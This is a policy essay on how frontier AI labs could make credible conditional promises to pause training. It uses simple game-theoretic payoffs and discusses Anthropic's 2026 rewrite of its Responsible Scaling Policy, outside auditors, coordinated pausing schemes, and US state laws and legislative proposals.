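A conditional promise can work without any fine. Suppose two labs each promise to pause for as long as the other does, and each has a chance v of noticing a breach in time to resume work before falling behind. A lab that cheats gets 1 if its rival notices in time and 4 if not, for an average of 4 − 3v. Each lab gets 3 if both pause, so cheating is worse on average if v is more than one-third.

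Each lab must still consider the chance that its rival never meant to pause. Let h be the chance that the rival is sincere. Pausing is the better choice when

3h + v(1 − h) > (4 − 3v)h + (1 − h).

If v is 50%, a lab should pause only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be sincere. If v is 80%, a 12.5% chance of sincerity is enough. Good verification therefore lets labs cooperate even when they trust each other very little.

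Labs that expect to face the same choice with every new model have another reason to cooperate. If the other lab would certainly notice a breach and would never cooperate again, a lab does better by keeping its promise as long as the chance of another round is above one-third. This reasoning fails for a lab that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead, and that model may also be the most dangerous one.

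The numbers in the table are assumptions, and other values change the problem. If a lab that continued alone got 2 points instead of 4, because its managers feared an accident, it would prefer to pause whenever its rival did. The same can happen in Carlsmith's model of two competing countries. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, is more pessimistic and thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If such a company prefers racing even to a joint pause, no conditional promise will persuade it to stop.

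### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own had become weaker before the company dropped it in February 2026. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy turned the original exception for extreme emergencies into a broader escape clause. If a rival was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, but it would then have to press the US government to act.

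Under its old policy, Anthropic started with demanding standards for future models and could relax them if rivals were careless. Under the rewritten policy, it starts with less demanding standards and will adopt stronger ones only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic had reasons other than the fear of falling behind. It wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies did not clearly show that the risk was high. By the time those studies ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic therefore had a weak case for asking others to act, at a time when the US government was more interested in competitiveness. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report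 that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Karnofsky also argued that the promise biased the company's judgement. If finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a pause of several years, staff had a strong reason to find that it had not. The imagined lab has the same problem, because a stricter promise to obey the alarm (the fifth premise) makes it more tempting to distort the reading (the fourth). Karnofsky thought that a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors recruit and raise money, and that whoever leads the race is in the best position to propose a draw.

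People who had relied on the promise objected, and Mowshowitz quotes several of them in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear". After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move.

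The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If he is right, Anthropic benefited from its promise and withdrew it before having to make the sacrifices it required.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, accepted part of this criticism. He wrote that many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound firmer than they were. He also recalled that staff were discussing something like the new policy in January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it. Karnofsky, however, said he had seen few specific examples of people making important decisions because of the promise. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent about the policy's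 limits and that the old policy was unworkable.

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic broke important promises and made it harder for labs and governments to trust each other. But he would rather a company withdraw a promise openly than break it silently or change the rule just before a release, and he does not argue that Anthropic should have paused simply because it once said it would. He wants Anthropic to stop calling its plans "commitments" and say instead what it is "intending" to do.

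Williams and Freund reach a similar view by comparing Anthropic's options. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise and explain why. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing the extra information that Anthropic now publishes.

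Openly withdrawing a promise to pause is much more useful to outsiders if the lab gives notice. Suppose the imagined lab could change its pause rule only for training runs that began at least six months after the announcement. Its rivals could then rely on the rule throughout a twelve-week run, even if they expected the lab to abandon it eventually.

Mowshowitz also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost. Anthropic's November delay was a step in that direction. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though some news reports described the six weeks as a delay to release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models. In his essay, which Lotz quotes,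 Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A company that voluntarily gives up six weeks probably cares about safety, at least under its current managers. But no rule required this delay, and Anthropic chose its timing and length. The delay is therefore weaker evidence that the company would obey a rule at a moment it had not chosen.

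### Publishing the rule and the record

The imagined lab could publish its forecasting question, its method and its 20% limit before each training run. This would help with the fourth premise, because managers could no longer change the wording without anyone noticing. But it would not make the forecast more accurate or prevent the lab from openly dropping the rule. The question would also need a precise test of whether a model can do AI research unaided, or the lab could face the kind of ambiguity that Anthropic described.

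Before the run, the lab could publish a cryptographic hash of the test, which is a short code calculated from the test file, and release the file itself afterward. Anyone could then recalculate the code and confirm that the lab had not altered the test. Keeping the file private until then would reduce the risk of the test leaking into training data.

A public log of forecasts and overrides would make a breach easier to discover, which strengthens the fifth and sixth premises. Over time, it would also provide evidence for the first premise, that the forecasts are accurate. With the warning system in the earlier example, one lab would record only about six alarms in a decade, compared with about 28 across five labs.

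Managers could leave inconvenient forecasts out of the log, so the forecasting system should immediately send every forecast to an outside body. If that body published them all right away, investors and rivals would react to a forecast of 19%, and managers would have even more reason to influence the next one. That would make the second premise harder to satisfy. The outside body could reduce this problem by waiting a few months to publish ordinary forecasts and publishing alarms and overrides immediately.

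### Forecasters and reviewers from outside

Putting outsiders in charge of the forecasts would support the fourth premise more than publishing them could. Alaga and Schuett's 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing* considers a single auditor that tests several developers' models. The auditor would apply the same tests and limits to everyone and would probably be less biased than a developer's own staff. Its access to the models would also let it check, to some extent, whether a developer had paused.

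Alaga and Schuett's auditor tests existing models, but a similar body could make forecasts. If it covered five labs that each trained four models a year, it would see 20 cases annually, which would help with the first premise. It could also use one company's models to check another's, which would help with the third premise, that AI systems report truthfully. But the body could not use its forecast to stop a training run unless the lab had agreed to be bound by it.

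Developers may refuse to give one auditor so much power, especially if its decisions depend on judgement. Alaga and Schuett also warn that a careless auditor could increase the risk, because some tests work by drawing out dangerous behaviour. Several auditors would share the power, but they might disagree about when a model was too dangerous.

Reviewers who check the lab's own forecasts would need less power. Anthropic says it will choose experts who are free of major conflicts of interest and have an incentive to be honest about its safety. But the company appoints them, and its policy requires their review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund call this arrangement "grading its own homework". Anthropic argues that no established organisations can do broader reviews, but Williams and Freund reply that it could help create some by committing to work with them.

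Anthropic has since gone further than its policy requires. In October it agreed to an assessment of its models and safety practices by METR, and Amodei writes that it has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees'. This makes it much more likely that someone will notice a broken promise. But the reviewers depend on Anthropic for their access. Paying them from a common fund and assigning them at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would weaken that dependence. Neither change would give them the power to stop a run, so the fifth premise would remain a problem.

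### Making an override harder

A default pause helps with the fifth premise because the work stops unless someone acts. Outsiders would have more reason to believe in the pause if the lab could not restart the work alone. For example, the lab could design its computing cluster so that large training runs stop unless an outside body renews their permission every week. The lab would be giving up some of its freedom, as Schelling recommended, though its own engineers might find a way around the control. A default pause does not solve the problem with the fourth premise, because staff could still clear the alarm with a weak argument.

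The lab could also allow only its board to override a trigger, and require the board to publish its reasons. Williams and Freund suggest a similar rule, that the board must approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability. Directors who sign a public explanation risk their own reputations if they decide badly. But they also have to consider the company's finances, so they are not independent judges. Mowshowitz doubts that even Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust deserves much confidence, given its membership and the company's past actions.

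Managers could bypass the board by changing the forecaster, as JPMorgan did with its risk model. So the rule would have to treat any change to the question, the limit or the forecasting system during a run as an override.

### Pausing together

None of these arrangements does much about the disadvantage of stopping while rivals continue. Alaga and Schuett's proposal addresses this directly. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses and the others are told. The others then stop developing and deploying similar models, restrict access to similar ones already in use, and hold back related research. Work resumes once the developers have analysed the danger and met a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

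Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who checks that labs pause | Who decides when work resumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | No reliable enforcement |
| A contract between developers | The other developers | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and continue |
| A shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not accept its power |
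| A legal duty | A regulator | The regulator | Legislators have to pass it |

Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor offers the best balance between what would be useful and what developers might accept. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to stop work. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer could instead make a separate agreement with a third party, such as the industry's Frontier Model Forum, though they leave the legal question to specialists.

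A joint pause based on forecasts would be harder to organise than one based on tests. If a finished model fails a test, another developer's experts can repeat the test. But if a lab announces a forecast of 27% for a model that does not exist yet, its rivals may suspect that it has fallen behind and wants everyone to stop. Alaga and Schuett note that developers who are behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. The labs would therefore need a forecaster they all trusted.

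False alarms would also spread. Suppose five labs are each training a safe model, and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm. If any alarm stops all five, the chance of an unnecessary joint pause is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The labs could reduce this by asking the shared auditor to confirm each alarm before the others stop.

Finally, a developer outside the agreement limits how long the others can pause without losing their lead. If it is four months behind them, it will catch up during a four-month pause.

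### What the law punishes

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, but none sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, and requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

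California could use SB 53 to indirectly punish a lab for failing to pause. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer fails to follow its own published framework. If the imagined lab put its 20% limit in that framework and then ignored a forecast of 27%, it would break the law. But the lab can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy might not be enforceable under SB 53.

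A $1 million fine would have little effect by itself. If a pause costs a developer $10 million a day, the fine equals the cost of less than two and a half hours of pausing. The law could also discourage firm promises, because a developer with a vague framework has less to violate.

State laws help outsiders discover a broken promise to pause. Employees can report one with legal protection, and California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. From 2028, auditors in Illinois could provide another check. These provisions would be more valuable if discovery led to a serious penalty. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a duty to stop, but it lets developers decide for themselves which risks are unacceptable.

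The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories called it "morally binding" and left open the possibility of later legislation (webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". A company that broke the accord might be embarrassed, but it would not be fined.

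### Proposals for a joint slowdown

The employees who signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any single lab from slowing down. They asked for international tools rather than for their companies to stop alone. In the two-lab game, those tools would improve verification and let the labs make conditional promises.

The letter does not specify what those tools should be. IFP, a US think tank, calls "pacing" a vague term and proposes defining it with if-then thresholds. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm. If a company passed a threshold, it would have an incentive to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. A company that kept earning money from its computers would lose less during a pause, so a smaller penalty would be enough to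 make it keep its promise.

IFP also recommends a consortium to develop verification technology and a data centre in which outsiders could verify all the work. With such methods, one lab could check whether another had stopped a large training run. They would be less useful for detecting continued small-scale research into better training methods.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei's essay of November 30 proposes specific legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases, and quote him as saying that "the only way to ensure universal compliance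 is to mandate it in law".

Anthropic's wait is only 14 days, though Amodei says the company may lengthen it. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delays would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

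A fixed wait avoids many of the problems of a forecast-triggered pause. It needs no forecast, so the first three premises do not matter, and managers have no estimate to distort. An embedded evaluator could check the lab's records for whether anyone had used the new model too soon. But the wait delays safe and dangerous models equally, and it ends on schedule even if the danger remains. A law could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum wait for every model and extending it when an outside forecaster's estimate was too high.

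On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Labs would prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would use regulation to protect companies already ahead. He argued that large labs with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are developing. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that users can download and modify.

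Legislators could answer much of Sacks's objection by limiting the rules to the largest developers. New York, for example, requires safety frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a rule covering only the leaders would let smaller rivals catch up during each wait, so the threshold would have to be low enough to include every developer close to the frontier.

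The suspicion about motives is harder to answer, because a joint slowdown does tend to preserve the leader's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down. Karpf thinks people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. A rule that helps Anthropic could still be a good one, but Anthropic's stake in it is a strong reason for someone else to set the threshold and choose the forecaster.
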